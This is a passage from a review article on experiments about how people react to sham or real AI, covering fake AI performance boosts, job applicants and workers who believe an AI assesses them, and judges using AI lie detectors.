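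If the result holds up, being honest about a system's accuracy would do little to reduce the effect of surveillance. An employer who described an emotion detector as right three times in four might make people nearly as cautious as one who called it perfect. The students were also mostly informing on somebody else, and a fake machine roughly doubled the share of people who reported a cheating teammate.

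### What people expect of an AI that isn't there

Computer scientists have run similar experiments with pretend AI assistants. They call the result the placebo effect of AI, although they disagree about whether a raised expectation is enough to count as a placebo effect.

Kosch and colleagues asked people online to unscramble words. They told some participants that an AI would adjust the difficulty to suit them, either by tracking their errors or by using a webcam to read stress from their faces and heart rates. In fact, nothing adjusted the difficulty. In the first experiment, each participant got one version of this description. In the second, each solved 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it.

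In a laboratory experiment for *AI enhances our performance*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) flashed a letter on a screen for a twentieth of a second and asked participants which of two letters it was. Electrodes on the participants' fingers supposedly let an AI adapt the pace of the task to their stress. Each participant did half the trials with the AI "active" and half with it "inactive".

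Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, used an ordinary office mouse, because some companies already sell mice as "AI-assisted". Students clicked on targets in three rounds. In one round, the mouse was presented as an ordinary mouse. In another, a pop-up announced that machine learning would correct jerky movements, and the researchers staged a small connection error to make the claim convincing. In the third, students rested their left hand on a dummy sensor that supposedly sent their heart rate and perspiration to an AI.

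| Experiment | People analysed | Expectation with the sham and without | Performance with the sham and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues, first | 255 of 369 | Higher for the error-tracking "AI"; no clear difference for the webcam "AI" | 71.1% (error-tracking) and 67.6% (webcam) of puzzles solved; 70.6% without |
| Kosch and colleagues, second | 75 of 100 | 24.4 of 40 puzzles; 21.1 without | 61.2% of puzzles solved; 60.8% without |
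| Kloft and colleagues, laboratory | 64 of 66 (58 for performance) | 142 of 200 letters; 130 without | 90.1% correct in 604 milliseconds; 89.4% in 611 without |
| Von Felten and colleagues | 28 | 5.6 on a scale of 1 to 7 for both shams; 3.6 without | 8.2% and 9.0% of clicks missed; 9.0% without |

Expectations rose in nearly every comparison, even for a device as familiar as a mouse. In the second word-puzzle experiment, people solved about 24 of the 40 puzzles in both rounds. Their forecast for the round with the AI was almost exactly right, but their forecast for the round without it was three puzzles too low, so they were giving the AI credit for work they could do alone.

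Using the sham did not correct this. Participants in that experiment lowered their performance ratings after the puzzles, but by about the same amount in both rounds, so the gap between the rounds remained. In the first experiment, people with the error-tracking "AI" could have tested it, because a run of wrong answers should have brought easier words. They still rated the puzzles as better adapted to them than the group without an AI did (4.3 against 3.5 out of 7). Most of the students with the ordinary mouse thought they had noticed the AI's support. Many called the "machine learning" mouse smoother or faster, and a few complained that it made them overshoot the target. None suspected a trick, even when the researchers asked about deception.

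Kloft and colleagues also tried to lower expectations. They told half of their laboratory participants that the AI had improved earlier users' performance, and the other half that it had worsened performance and raised stress, and that it was "unreliable" and "risky". Both groups expected to do better with the AI. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, concluded in Aalto University's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance* that telling people a program doesn't work is not enough to turn them into "AI doomers".

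The group that read the bad description did expect less, by roughly half a point on a seven-point scale, though the estimate was uncertain enough to include no difference. In an online follow-up, all 90 participants read the bad description, and about half had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue. The others expected about 20 more correct answers with the AI than without it. Those who had to answer the questions expected about 3 more, which was not distinguishable from none. Both groups still thought that the AI would make them faster and better overall. One participant reasoned that AI improves performance in general and wrote, "I have no doubt that this one will do the same." A warning therefore helps somewhat if people take it in, but the disclaimers that come with commercial software seldom check whether users have understood them.

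### Whether the belief changes what they do

There is much less evidence that a sham AI makes people perform better. Kosch and colleagues found no difference in the number of puzzles solved, and the data from their second experiment favoured no difference over some difference by almost eight to one. Von Felten and colleagues found no difference in speed, errors, workload or usability.

Kloft and colleagues reported that participants responded 7 milliseconds faster, about 1%, with the sham AI, which the university's headline presents as a boost. Participants gained three times as much from practice between the first and second halves of the session. The regression let typical speed vary from person to person but treated the sham's effect as the same for everyone. If the effect does vary, chance could easily produce an average difference this small among 58 people. Kloft and colleagues also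 fitted a more elaborate model, which treats a decision as the gradual accumulation of evidence up to a threshold, and concluded that people gather evidence faster when they think an AI is helping. That conclusion comes from the same response times, so it isn't independent evidence of an improvement.

After the experiment, 27 participants said they had fully believed in the AI, 27 said they had been partly suspicious and 10 said they had not believed in it. The speed-up was similar in all three groups, which Kloft and colleagues took as a sign that the effect is robust. But this raises another doubt, because if belief caused the effect, it should have been weakest among those who had not believed. Perhaps seeing the word "active" on the screen made people concentrate, or perhaps some participants began to doubt the AI only when they learned about the trick, but said they had doubted it all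 along.

Kosch and colleagues also found that people who expected more from the webcam AI tended to improve more with it (a correlation of 0.28), but the researchers didn't assign those expectations at random. Someone who did the AI round second, after practising on 40 puzzles, had good reason to expect a better score and would probably get one. Von Felten and colleagues looked for the same link between expectation and performance with the mouse and did not find it.

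Reviewing this research, von Felten and colleagues call the effects on objective performance inconsistent and often absent. They suggest that the effects may depend on context, or that improvised tasks such as word puzzles measure performance poorly. Sample size is another explanation. Reliably detecting an effect as small as the one Kloft and colleagues reported would take roughly 550 participants, and von Felten and colleagues had 28. Their result doesn't rule out a gain of 1%, but it makes a large one unlikely.

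Belief appears to have more influence on choices than on skill. Kloft and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment, by Steeven Villa and others, on sham technology that was supposed to enhance people's abilities. Participants who expected a lot from the technology took greater risks than people without it. If the comparison selected people by how much they expected, some of the difference may reflect personality, since confident people may take more risks anyway. The result is still plausible, because people can decide to take a bigger gamble or admit to something, whereas they can't solve a harder anagram by believing in a machine. The bogus pipeline also affects a choice, since participants decide what to tell the experimenter. Most of the behaviour that surveillance might change is a choice too, such as hiding a mood or staying quiet in a meeting. The null results for puzzles and mouse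 clicks are therefore poor evidence that sham surveillance would have no effect.

Advice may be an exception. Von Felten and colleagues cite a study in which calling an ordinary statistical model "AI" changed people's opinion of it but not how far they followed its advice.

### Invented predictions

The AI in those experiments never told participants anything about themselves. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, 238 people filled in mock astrology and personality tests and played a simulated investment game. They then read predictions about their future investing, some supposedly based on an AI's analysis, some on their zodiac sign and some on their personality. The researchers had made up all the predictions and randomly assigned each participant good or bad news.

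People who got good news rated the validity of the AI's prediction 5.1 out of 7. They rated predictions from astrology 0.66 lower, and those from personality psychology about the same as the AI's. Bad news lowered the rating by 1.19, to about 3.9, just below the middle of the scale. People thus believed the flattering predictions and were neutral about the unflattering ones. This matters for hiring and surveillance, where a system's unfavourable verdicts cause most of the harm. A rejected candidate may be less inclined to accept an invented assessment than the ratings for good news suggest, but the recruiter who reads it doesn't have the same reason to doubt it.

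People who believed the astrological predictions tended to believe the AI's too, as did people who scored higher on a questionnaire about paranormal beliefs. Perceived validity was about 1.6 points higher among the highest scorers than among the lowest. The researchers found no evidence that analytical thinkers were more sceptical. Each participant rated all three kinds of prediction, and some people give high ratings to everything, which may have strengthened the link between the ratings. The experiment included no genuine predictions, so it can't show whether people would have rated them higher than the fakes.

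### The distance from belief to harm

None of these researchers measured harm. The closest finding is greater risk-taking, which would cost people something if the money were real. Admissions to a bogus pipeline cause little beyond embarrassment in a psychology department, but somebody could miss out on a job by making the same admission in an interview. The sham assistants gave no advice, so nobody could be harmed by following bad advice, which is the main danger for a detective or a recruiter. Von Felten and colleagues note that they used a low-stakes task and did not test for harm. They think false AI labels could plausibly lead to misplaced reliance in clinics and workplaces.

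The participants were students, people who answered advertisements and paid online volunteers. Most sessions lasted between ten minutes and a little over an hour, and anybody could leave. It is hard to know whether the effects would be larger or smaller at work. A worker has months to test the machine and compare notes with colleagues, which could weaken a false belief. But she also has a salary to lose, and hiding her feelings, which is easy for an hour, could become exhausting over a year.

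The method also relies on lying to people. Aguinis and Handelsman (1997) complained that psychologists had discussed the ethics of the bogus pipeline soon after its invention and then ignored the subject. Experimenters normally reveal the trick at the end of the session to undo the deception, but this doesn't always work. Cherry reported that some participants refused to believe the machine was a fake, and other researchers met people who insisted, after hearing the truth, that the machine had read them accurately.

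## Experiments on job applicants and workers who think an AI is judging them

Unlike volunteers solving word puzzles, job applicants have a reason to act on their beliefs about a machine, because they want the job. Several research teams have therefore studied people who expect an AI to assess them. Most teams tell one group of participants that an AI will judge them and another that a person will, and keep everything else the same. A difference between the groups then comes from what people believe about AI as a judge. The comparison can't show how being judged itself affects people, because both groups expect it.

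### Applicants who stress their logic

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 participants. People described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expected an AI to assess them, which Goergen and colleagues call the AI assessment effect. The table gives five of the results.

| Setting | People | Measure | Expected an AI | Expected a human | Effect size |
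|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advert on Upwork, a freelancing site | 278 | Self-rating, 7 = most analytical | 4.41 | 4.02 | d = 0.25 |
| Imagined college application | 513 | Analytical approach, out of 7 | 6.00 | 5.59 | d = 0.44 |
| Imagined job application, representative US sample | 1,166 | Self-rating, 1 = most analytical | 2.54 | 3.00 | d = 0.30 |
| Imagined assessment, with a third group that had no assessor | 1,138 | Analytical approach, out of 7 | 5.85 | 5.60 | d = 0.26 |
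| Entry to a research pool | 1,789 | Ranking of qualities, lower = more analytical | 16 | 18 | r = 0.11 |

In the college experiment, people also played down their intuition, rating it 4.20 when they thought an AI was judging them and 4.82 when they thought a person was. In the representative sample, the effect was stronger among younger people, but knowing more about AI or liking it made no detectable difference.

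The research pool came closest to a real application because the answers affected who got in. Participants ranked eight qualities, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The positions of the four analytical qualities add up to 10 if they all come first and 26 if they all come last. The gap between 16 and 18 means the analytical qualities ranked about half a place higher on average.

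People also describe themselves differently when they expect a human assessor. In the experiment with a third group, people with no assessor in mind rated their analytical approach 5.42. Expecting a human raised the rating by 0.18, and expecting an AI raised it by 0.43. Goergen and colleagues treat 5.42 as an approximation of the truth, which is reasonable, though people also flatter themselves in ordinary surveys.

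### Whether belief is the cause

Goergen and colleagues think applicants behave this way because they believe that AI prioritizes analysis and neglects intuition and feeling. In the college experiment, people expected the AI to put more emphasis on analytical traits than a human would (5.79 against 4.19 out of 7), and those who believed this more strongly changed their behavior more. That link is only a correlation, so the researchers ran two more experiments in which they tried to change the belief.

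In the first, with 2,321 people, one group had to write down why its expectations about the algorithm might be wrong. This group presented itself as no more analytical than people who expected a human. In the second, with 2,370 people, one group read that it is wrong to think algorithms can't process emotions, and had to give a reason why an algorithm might focus on emotions. This group presented itself as less analytical than people who expected a human.

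This is fairly strong evidence that the belief matters, with two weaknesses. In the first experiment, more than a fifth of the people who had to write reasons dropped out, compared with about 3% of the others, so those who stayed may have been unusually reflective or cooperative. The writing exercise also removed the whole gap in behaviour, but in a pretest it closed only a little over half of the gap in belief, so it may have worked partly by making people stop and think about how to describe themselves.

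Some employers tell applicants that an AI does the first screening and a person makes the final decision. In an experiment with 2,330 people, this combination reduced the effect but did not remove it. The median ranking was 18 for an AI alone, 19 for the combination and 20 for a human alone.

### Who would get the job

Goergen and colleagues also simulated hiring by an employer who wants candidates with an analytical score above 6 out of 7. They used data from the experiment in which people described themselves twice, at least four days apart. At that threshold, 27% of participants would get the job only if an AI assessed them.

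Some of that 27% is probably random variation, because people rarely answer a questionnaire the same way twice. Among those who switched between assessors, the average difference was 0.48 points, but the published statistics imply that individual differences had a standard deviation of about 1.2. If these differences followed a bell curve, roughly a third of people described themselves as less analytical for the AI than for the human. The 27% would be easier to interpret alongside the equivalent figure for people who faced the same kind of assessor both times.

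The effect of inflated scores also depends on how the employer selects people. If all applicants inflate their scores by the same amount, an employer who accepts everyone above a fixed mark will accept more people, while one who hires the top ten will hire the same ten. The ten can change if some applicants inflate their scores more than others.

The same unevenness lowers a tool's validity. Suppose that a questionnaire would measure analytical thinking perfectly if everyone answered honestly. Let $\sigma_T$ be the standard deviation of applicants' true scores and $\sigma_A$ the standard deviation of the amounts they add to impress the AI. If those amounts are unrelated to the true scores, the correlation between recorded and true scores is

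$$r = \frac{\sigma_T}{\sqrt{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_A^2}}.$$

If everyone adds the same amount, $\sigma_A$ is zero and the correlation stays at 1. If the additions vary half as much as the true scores, the correlation falls to 0.89, and if they vary just as much, to 0.71. A vendor who tested the questionnaire on volunteers with nothing to gain could truthfully report a correlation of 1, while an employer whose applicants' additions vary as much as their true scores would get 0.71. The software is the same in both cases, so the loss of accuracy comes entirely from what applicants believe.

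Real cases are more complicated than the formula. An applicant who guesses correctly what an assessor wants may have a skill that is useful at work, in which case the inflation carries some information. Goergen and colleagues, however, cite research linking misrepresentation by applicants to worse job performance.

### Evidence from real applicants

The Upwork study involved real freelancers. The researchers posted two adverts for an event planner that were identical except that one said an AI would assess applications and the other said a person would. The difference between the two groups was only just statistically significant, and the researchers could not guarantee random assignment. The freelancers also chose whether to apply, so the two adverts may have attracted different people. The application form directly asked them to convince the AI or the recruiter, and then asked whether they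 were analytical or intuitive, which is a much more obvious hint than most employers give.

The other field study surveyed 1,421 people who had just played hiring games made by a company called Equalture. The company had not told them who or what was assessing them. They rated who they thought it was, from 1 (only a human) to 7 (only an algorithm), and how much they had adapted their behaviour. The average guess was 4.7, and people who suspected an algorithm more strongly also reported adapting more (r = 0.12).

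The survey is weak evidence that applicants changed their behaviour because of an AI that didn't exist. Rotterdam School of Management (2025), where Klesse works, describes the firm's software as not using AI. But the survey asked about an "algorithm", and software that computes scores from a game uses an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word, so many of the applicants who adapted to one may have been right about what was assessing them. The survey does suggest that people act on guesses about their assessor when nobody tells them anything.

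The correlation is also tiny. Suspicion of an algorithm accounts for about 1.4% of the variation in how much people said they adapted. Anxiety may explain the link, since anxious applicants may both speculate more about the assessor and try harder to please it. Adapting may not have changed applicants' scores either. Equalture says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that its games are hard to fake because they score what people do in real time. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but a game is plausibly harder to steer than a question about your personality.

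### Exaggeration in one-way interviews

Akshat Lakhiwal of the University of Georgia and three colleagues studied hundreds of online job seekers in one-way video interviews, where applicants record answers to set questions without an interviewer present. They published the results as *From Opacity to Transparency*. According to the University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?*, applicants admitted to considerably more exaggeration and deceptive embellishment when they knew that an AI would evaluate them, and an analysis of the videos confirmed this. When asked whether this was ethical, they said it was necessary in an unpredictable process.

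The AI evaluator, a kind that the industry favours, gave applicants who exaggerated the same scores as applicants who really had the qualifications. Human evaluators generally gave the exaggerators lower scores. In this case, applicants exaggerated more because an AI was judging them, and the AI was worse than a person at noticing, so the employer lost in two ways.

The researchers then told one group what the AI would look for (facial expressions, the sentiment of the words, and certain keywords) and which qualities it would rate. These applicants were as authentic as those who expected a human. This fits the finding that correcting beliefs about AI removes the analytical shift, and it goes against employers' usual worry that applicants who know the criteria will game them. Lakhiwal acknowledges that other research has found such gaming. Applicants could be authentic and still game the criteria,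 since someone who knows that the software counts keywords can use more of them without lying.

Applicants already try this without official information. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), a study of AI interviewers based on interviews and Reddit comments, found 41 Reddit users and 9 interviewees who described deliberately using particular keywords. Others had a language model write their answers or a voice bot deliver them. People who post about beating AI interviews are hardly typical applicants, but this behaviour goes well beyond rating oneself as more "analytical".

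The design of the interview also affects how applicants say they present themselves. Suen and Hung (2024) built three interfaces for AI video interviews and asked real applicants how they had presented themselves. In *Revealing the influence of AI and its interfaces*, they report that some interfaces increased honest or deceptive self-presentation and others reduced it. An average effect of AI on applicants may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of any particular hiring system.

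People waiting for an algorithm's verdict may disguise themselves, but people who have seen one may drift towards it, which can make a bad tool look better than it is. In *Mirror Mirror on the Wall*, Bauer and Gill (2023) showed people algorithmic scores of themselves that were fundamentally wrong, and their behaviour moved towards the scores. An employer who then compared the scores with behaviour would overestimate the algorithm's accuracy.

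### Who loses

An applicant who gets a job by exaggerating is better off, at least until the job turns out not to suit her. Her exaggeration most clearly harms the honest applicant ranked just below her, and it also harms the employer if it hires the wrong person.

Applicants can also hurt themselves by underrating the AI. Someone who hides her intuition because she thinks AI can't recognise it conceals a strength if the tool does score warmth or judgment. Goergen and colleagues found that people who expected an AI to assess them also described themselves as less creative, less willing to take risks and less concerned with ethical and social matters. Hiding those traits would hurt an applicant if the employer wanted them.

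None of these experiments followed applicants into a job, so the harm is inferred. The shift is modest, roughly a quarter to half a point on a seven-point scale compared with a human assessor, and people in a paid online study see the words "AI" or "algorithm" just before they answer. Real applicants may spend days preparing, which could correct or exaggerate their beliefs. Findings about the direction of the shift may also soon be out of date, since people who talk to chatbots about their feelings may no longer think of AI as coldly logical. Goergen and colleagues call for new tests with generative AI for a similar reason.

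Disclosure laws may make the problem more common. The EU's AI Act, New York City's Local Law 144 and an Illinois law on video interviews require employers to disclose their use of AI. If employers disclose nothing more, applicants have to guess the criteria. Rotterdam School of Management advises employers to state the criteria as well, and to audit their systems for changes in how applicants behave.

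### Workers with an AI for a judge

Employers have a strong financial reason to let AI judge workers' output as well as job applicants. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid three graduate students $6,480 to grade picture captions that ChatGPT graded for $11.67. The captions came from 208 online workers, who each described 20 pictures and earned a dollar for each caption ranked in the top 30%. Some knew that a graduate student would rank their captions, and others knew that ChatGPT would.

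Workers judged by ChatGPT wrote more in less time, averaging 251 characters in 85 seconds compared with 229 in 94 seconds. Their captions were slightly worse than others of the same length, by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation, whether people or an AI graded them, but not necessarily worse overall, because they were longer. These workers were also nearly twice as likely to use outside tools, which the researchers detected mainly by looking for pasted text. Outside tools don't explain the lower quality at a given length, because captions written with them tended to be better.

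In two of the four experiments in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024), the AI was fake. Students brainstormed ideas for a theme park over Zoom while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" supposedly monitored them. The feed was just a Zoom account that the researchers had created. After three minutes, the research assistant or the feed told the students that they weren't producing enough ideas.

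In an experiment with 157 students, 31% of those watched by the "AI" later criticised the surveillance, compared with 7% of those watched by the assistant. Working alone afterwards, they also came up with 27% fewer ideas (6.1 against 8.4). But the assistant had spoken to students and left the call in between, while the "AI" feed stayed throughout and sent text. Schlund and Zitek repeated the experiment with 117 people, with both watchers staying throughout and sending text. This time 12% of those watched by the "AI" criticised the surveillance, compared with none of those watched by the assistant, and the gap in ideas narrowed to 20%, with a wide margin of error. Students watched by the "AI" also felt less autonomy, which statistically accounted for their criticism but not for why they had fewer ideas. Schlund and Zitek suggest that people may have found the AI cold or had trouble concentrating.

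The other two experiments asked people to recall or imagine being monitored. In one, 107 people recalled being monitored by an AI and by a person, and they remembered having less autonomy under the AI and a stronger desire to resist it. In the other, 814 people imagined working in a call centre that analysed their calls. When the purpose was to evaluate them, they expected less autonomy under an algorithm than under a person (2.5 against 2.9 out of 7) and were slightly more inclined to quit, though the second difference was not statistically significant. When the purpose was to help them improve, both differences disappeared. Employers can't always use this remedy, because workers wouldn't believe that software for catching theft is meant to help them improve.

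Nobody in these experiments worked unwatched, so the students under the "AI" may have done worse than usual, or those under the assistant may have done better. *Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, 2025) helps separate these possibilities because it included people who worked without controls. The study paired 244 workers, mostly students, with a boss who profited from their output. The workers dragged sliders to the midpoint of a line, and in each round either the boss or an algorithm decided whether they had to complete a minimum number of sliders to get paid. The workers didn't know that the algorithm was in effect a coin flip.

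A minimum imposed by a human raised output by about 2.4 sliders, on an average of about 28, while a minimum imposed by the algorithm made no detectable difference. The detailed results suggest that this is because workers whom a human chose to trust without a minimum did the least, not because people don't bother to work for a machine. Compared with that group, workers with a human-imposed minimum did 2.4 more sliders, those with an algorithm-imposed minimum did 2.3 more, and those whom the algorithm left alone did 2.1 more. People may relax when a human boss chooses to trust them. The pattern could also be chance, since the difference between human and algorithmic control was only marginally significant, and the researchers' planned analysis of the first round found no effects.

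Workers in this experiment reported lower motivation when a human imposed a minimum (3.4 out of 5, against 4.0 without one), but not when the algorithm did. Someone who thinks a machine made the decision has less reason to feel insulted by it.

### Why some people prefer the algorithm

That fits earlier experiments that seem to contradict Schlund and Zitek. Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, ran five experiments with about 3,500 people. In each, people accepted tracking more readily from technology alone than from a human. When 117 students chose an app to track them during a test, 79% picked the version run by an algorithm over the one with a human analyst. Business students rated a job where an algorithm analysed data from their smart badges more attractive than one where a person did (3.5 against 2.7 out of 7), and expected to worry less in that job about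 other people's opinions of them.

Schlund and Zitek's explanation is that people like algorithms for feedback and dislike them for evaluation. That can't fully explain the results, because Raveendhran and Fast told some participants that the company would use the badge data for personnel decisions, and they still preferred the algorithm. The two teams also used versions of the same questionnaire about autonomy, so they probably weren't measuring different things.

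The human's role may explain more of the difference in results. In Raveendhran and Fast's experiments, software collected the same data in both conditions, and in one of them a human also saw it. In Schlund and Zitek's, a human replaced the algorithm as the judge of someone's work. People may be glad to lose an onlooker but resent losing a judge who could understand their circumstances. The kind of data probably matters too. Smart badges record whom you talk to, which is embarrassing if a colleague sees it, whereas a brainstorming student wants credit for ideas she hasn't typed yet. Also, Raveendhran and Fast's participants were mostly choosing or imagining a system, while Schlund and Zitek's students had just received negative feedback from one. Neither team varied the human's role and the kind of data separately, which could test these explanations.

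People preferred monitoring by an algorithm to monitoring by a human, but they disliked both. Both badge jobs scored below the midpoint of the scale, and when Raveendhran and Fast added an option without tracking, people preferred it to either one. In another of their experiments, the presence of monitoring mattered several times as much as whether an algorithm or a human did it. Of the people who imagined a company without monitoring, 82% liked the situation, compared with 47% under an algorithm and about 41% under a human.

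## Experiments on people who judge others with an AI's help

When a recruiter or a detective misjudges an AI tool, someone else is usually harmed. Researchers study this by asking people to judge strangers with the help of a tool, then checking the judgments against the truth. Most of these experiments are about detecting lies, because researchers can set them up so that they know which statements are false.

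### A lie detector that judges could take or leave

Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, asked 986 people to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, with a £2 bonus if a later reader believed the false one. They then trained Google's language model BERT to tell the true statements from the false ones. The trained model classified 67% of the statements correctly. It caught 81% of the lies but also labelled 47% of the true statements as lies.

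Another 2,040 people then judged one statement each. They earned £0.50 for a correct answer, and they knew that half of the statements were false and that an accusation could cost the author a bonus. The researchers divided them at random into four groups of 510:

- The no-tool group judged unaided.
- The blocked group could ask to buy the classifier's verdict for £0.05, but the researchers withheld it from everyone who asked and refunded the money.
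- The forced group saw the verdict whether they wanted it or not.
- The choice group got the same offer as the blocked group, and buyers received the verdict.

None of them learned how accurate the classifier was. The last two columns of the table show the number of accusations against the 255 liars and the 255 honest authors in each group, calculated from the published percentages.

| Group | Judges who accused | Correct judgments | Liars accused | Honest authors accused |
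|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 19% | 46% | 40 | 58 |
| Blocked | 23% | 48% | 55 | 63 |
| Forced | 30% | 56% | 94 | 61 |
| Choice | 32% | 51% | 83 | 79 |

Unaided judges did no better than chance, and only one in five accused the author. Seeing the AI's verdict raised accusations by about half, but not every extra accusation was harmful. The forced group accused more than twice as many liars as the no-tool group, while the number of honest authors it accused was barely higher. In the choice group, accusations of both liars and honest authors rose.

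The choice group's average combines buyers and non-buyers of the verdict, who behaved very differently. Only 31% of the group bought the verdict, and 88% of those buyers followed it. Buyers accused the author 85% of the time when the verdict was "lie" and 6% when it was "truth". Members who didn't buy it accused at the same rate as people who had never heard of the classifier.

The researchers included the blocked group because buyers might have been suspicious people to begin with. In that group, 32% asked for the verdict but didn't get it, and 28% of those who asked accused the author. In the choice group, 58% of buyers accused the author. Both sets of people had asked for the verdict, so the 30-point gap is the effect of receiving it. Knowing that a lie detector existed had little effect by itself, since chance could explain the difference between 19% and 23%.

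### Why people hesitate, and why a verdict helps them stop hesitating

According to truth-default theory, developed by the communication researcher Timothy Levine, people assume that others are honest unless something triggers suspicion, such as a contradiction or a warning. Accusing someone is also risky, because a mistaken accusation can stigmatise an innocent person and the accuser may have to answer for it. People who can't tell lies from truths therefore have good reason not to accuse anyone.

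Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that a machine's verdict weakens this restraint because it lets the accuser shift some of the responsibility. Their data support this only partly. Judges who said they would feel guilty about a false accusation were no more or less likely to want the verdict. Those who wanted it tended to believe the classifier was better than the average person, or better than they were, and that it made few false accusations. This suggests they wanted to be right as well as to have something to blame. However, they reported these beliefs after judging and may have adjusted them to fit what they had done.

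Judges who hadn't asked for a verdict kept much of their reluctance to accuse. In this forced group, 87% followed a verdict of "truth" but only 40% followed a verdict of "lie". Von Schenk and colleagues point out that the group's overall accusation rate is what one would expect if the third of people who would have bought the verdict obeyed it and everyone else ignored it. The same assumption predicts that 40% would accuse after "lie" and 16% after "truth". The actual figures were 40% and 13%, so the forced group was probably a mixture of people who obeyed the verdict and people who ignored it, rather than 510 people who each trusted the machine a little.

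### Belief or accuracy

The buyers were not necessarily credulous. The classifier's accusations were right 63% of the time, so a judge who wanted the £0.50 had good reason to follow them. But the 63% depends on half the statements being lies. If one in ten were a lie, only 16% of the same classifier's accusations would be correct. When fewer than about 37% of statements are lies, most of its accusations are wrong. An operator who learned to trust the tool in a test like this one and then used it on ordinary insurance claims would mostly accuse honest people.

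Experimenters can tell whether people respond to a tool's accuracy or to their beliefs about it only by varying the two separately. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) did so in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, using *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. They gave 545 people transcripts of five episodes and asked them to pick the genuine contestant. The participants then saw an AI's guess for each episode and could switch to it, with a $3 bonus at stake.

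The guesses came from GPT-4. The researchers chose the episodes to create advisers that were right in one, two or three cases out of five. They told only half of the participants how accurate their adviser was.

| Adviser's accuracy | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed | Change in participants' accuracy, hidden | Change in participants' accuracy, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
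| 20% | 22% of episodes | 14% | Down 5 points | None |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | Down 2 points (could be chance) | Up 2 points (could be chance) |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | Up 10 points | Up 10 points |

When the accuracy was hidden, people relied on all three advisers about equally and expected each to get roughly three out of five answers right. Reliance therefore depended on belief, and the advice did harm only when people believed an adviser was more accurate than it was, so this is a clear laboratory example of type (B). Showing people the accuracy reduced their reliance on the two weaker advisers but made little difference to the best one, because they had already estimated its accuracy correctly.

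Telling people the adviser's record did not fully protect them from bad advice. The adviser that was right 20% of the time was worse than a random choice among three contestants, yet people who knew its record still switched to its answer in 14% of episodes. They also finished no more accurate than the uninformed group (25% against 26%). The uninformed group happened to start out more accurate, so the evidence that bad advice hurt that group is the drop in accuracy from its first answers.

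### When the advice arrives

Two people who think equally well of a tool may still rely on it to different degrees. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, used the British show *Golden Balls*, in which two contestants talk briefly and then each secretly choose to split a prize or steal it. Nearly all promise to split, but 46% steal. Viewers of the conversations predicted the choice correctly 53.5% of the time, compared with 65.6% for an algorithm trained on faces, voices and words.

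In a second experiment, about 600 people each watched 20 clips and estimated the chance that a contestant would steal. For some of them, the algorithm flagged four clips as very likely or very unlikely to end in a theft. One group saw the flag before the clip and another saw it afterwards. Their average estimates were:

| | Flag for "very unlikely to steal" | Flag for "very likely to steal" | Gap |
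|---|---|---|---|
| Same clips without flags | 37% | 44% | 6 points |
| Flag after the clip | 36% | 53% | 16 points |
| Flag before the clip | 27% | 65% | 38 points |

Both groups thought the flags were right about 60% of the time, a slight underestimate, so a difference in perceived capability can't explain why flags shown first had more than twice the effect of flags shown last. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy attribute the gap to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what a person already thinks. Someone who expects a thief notices shifty behaviour, while someone who has already made up her mind weighs the flag against her own opinion. When participants explained their method afterwards, 71% of those who saw flags first said they had used the algorithm, compared with 35% of those who saw them last.

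Three-quarters of the flags were correct, so seeing them early made people more accurate. If most had been wrong, the same habit would have made people less accurate. A recruiter who opens an application already marked "poor fit" is like the viewers who saw the flag first. An employer could avoid this by having the recruiter and the software assess each application separately and asking a second person to settle disagreements.

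Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also sorted 13 earlier studies by when people received the advice. People tended to follow it in the nine studies where it came early, and mostly didn't in the four where it came late. The studies differed in many ways besides timing, with subjects ranging from radiology to restaurant inspections.

In a 1999 laboratory experiment on automation bias, 79% of participants agreed with a computer system that gave wrong legal advice. Agreement with wrong advice is a better measure of the bias than agreement in general, because following good advice is sensible. Distrust of AI doesn't reliably prevent automation bias. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which experts were more likely to accept a wrongly harsh decision if they thought it came from an AI rather than a person.

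### Judges who overrule the machine

Other experiments have found the opposite. In a 2021 study, a program could tell true statements from false ones 69% of the time, but accuracy fell to chance when people could adjust or overrule its verdicts.

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) looked at when people overrule an AI lie detector. The researchers showed each of 373 people ten statements about events such as operations and car accidents, with verdicts from a fictitious AI. They told half of the participants that the AI was 89% accurate and the other half that it was 54% accurate, and the verdicts matched those rates. Each verdict appeared on a slider from a confident "lie" to a confident "truth", and participants answered on the same kind of slider.

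People followed the more accurate AI more closely, but they softened both AIs' accusations. On a 100-point scale, they moved "lie" verdicts an average of 17 points towards truth with the 89% accurate AI and 22 points with the 54% accurate AI. They moved "truth" verdicts only 3 and 8 points towards lie, respectively. The more confident an accusation was, the further they moved it.

Part of that last result comes from the slider's design. A participant who ignored the AI and always answered near the middle would be far from every confident verdict and close to every hesitant one. But this would apply equally to verdicts of "truth", and people did not make larger adjustments to those as confidence rose, so some of the resistance was specific to accusations.

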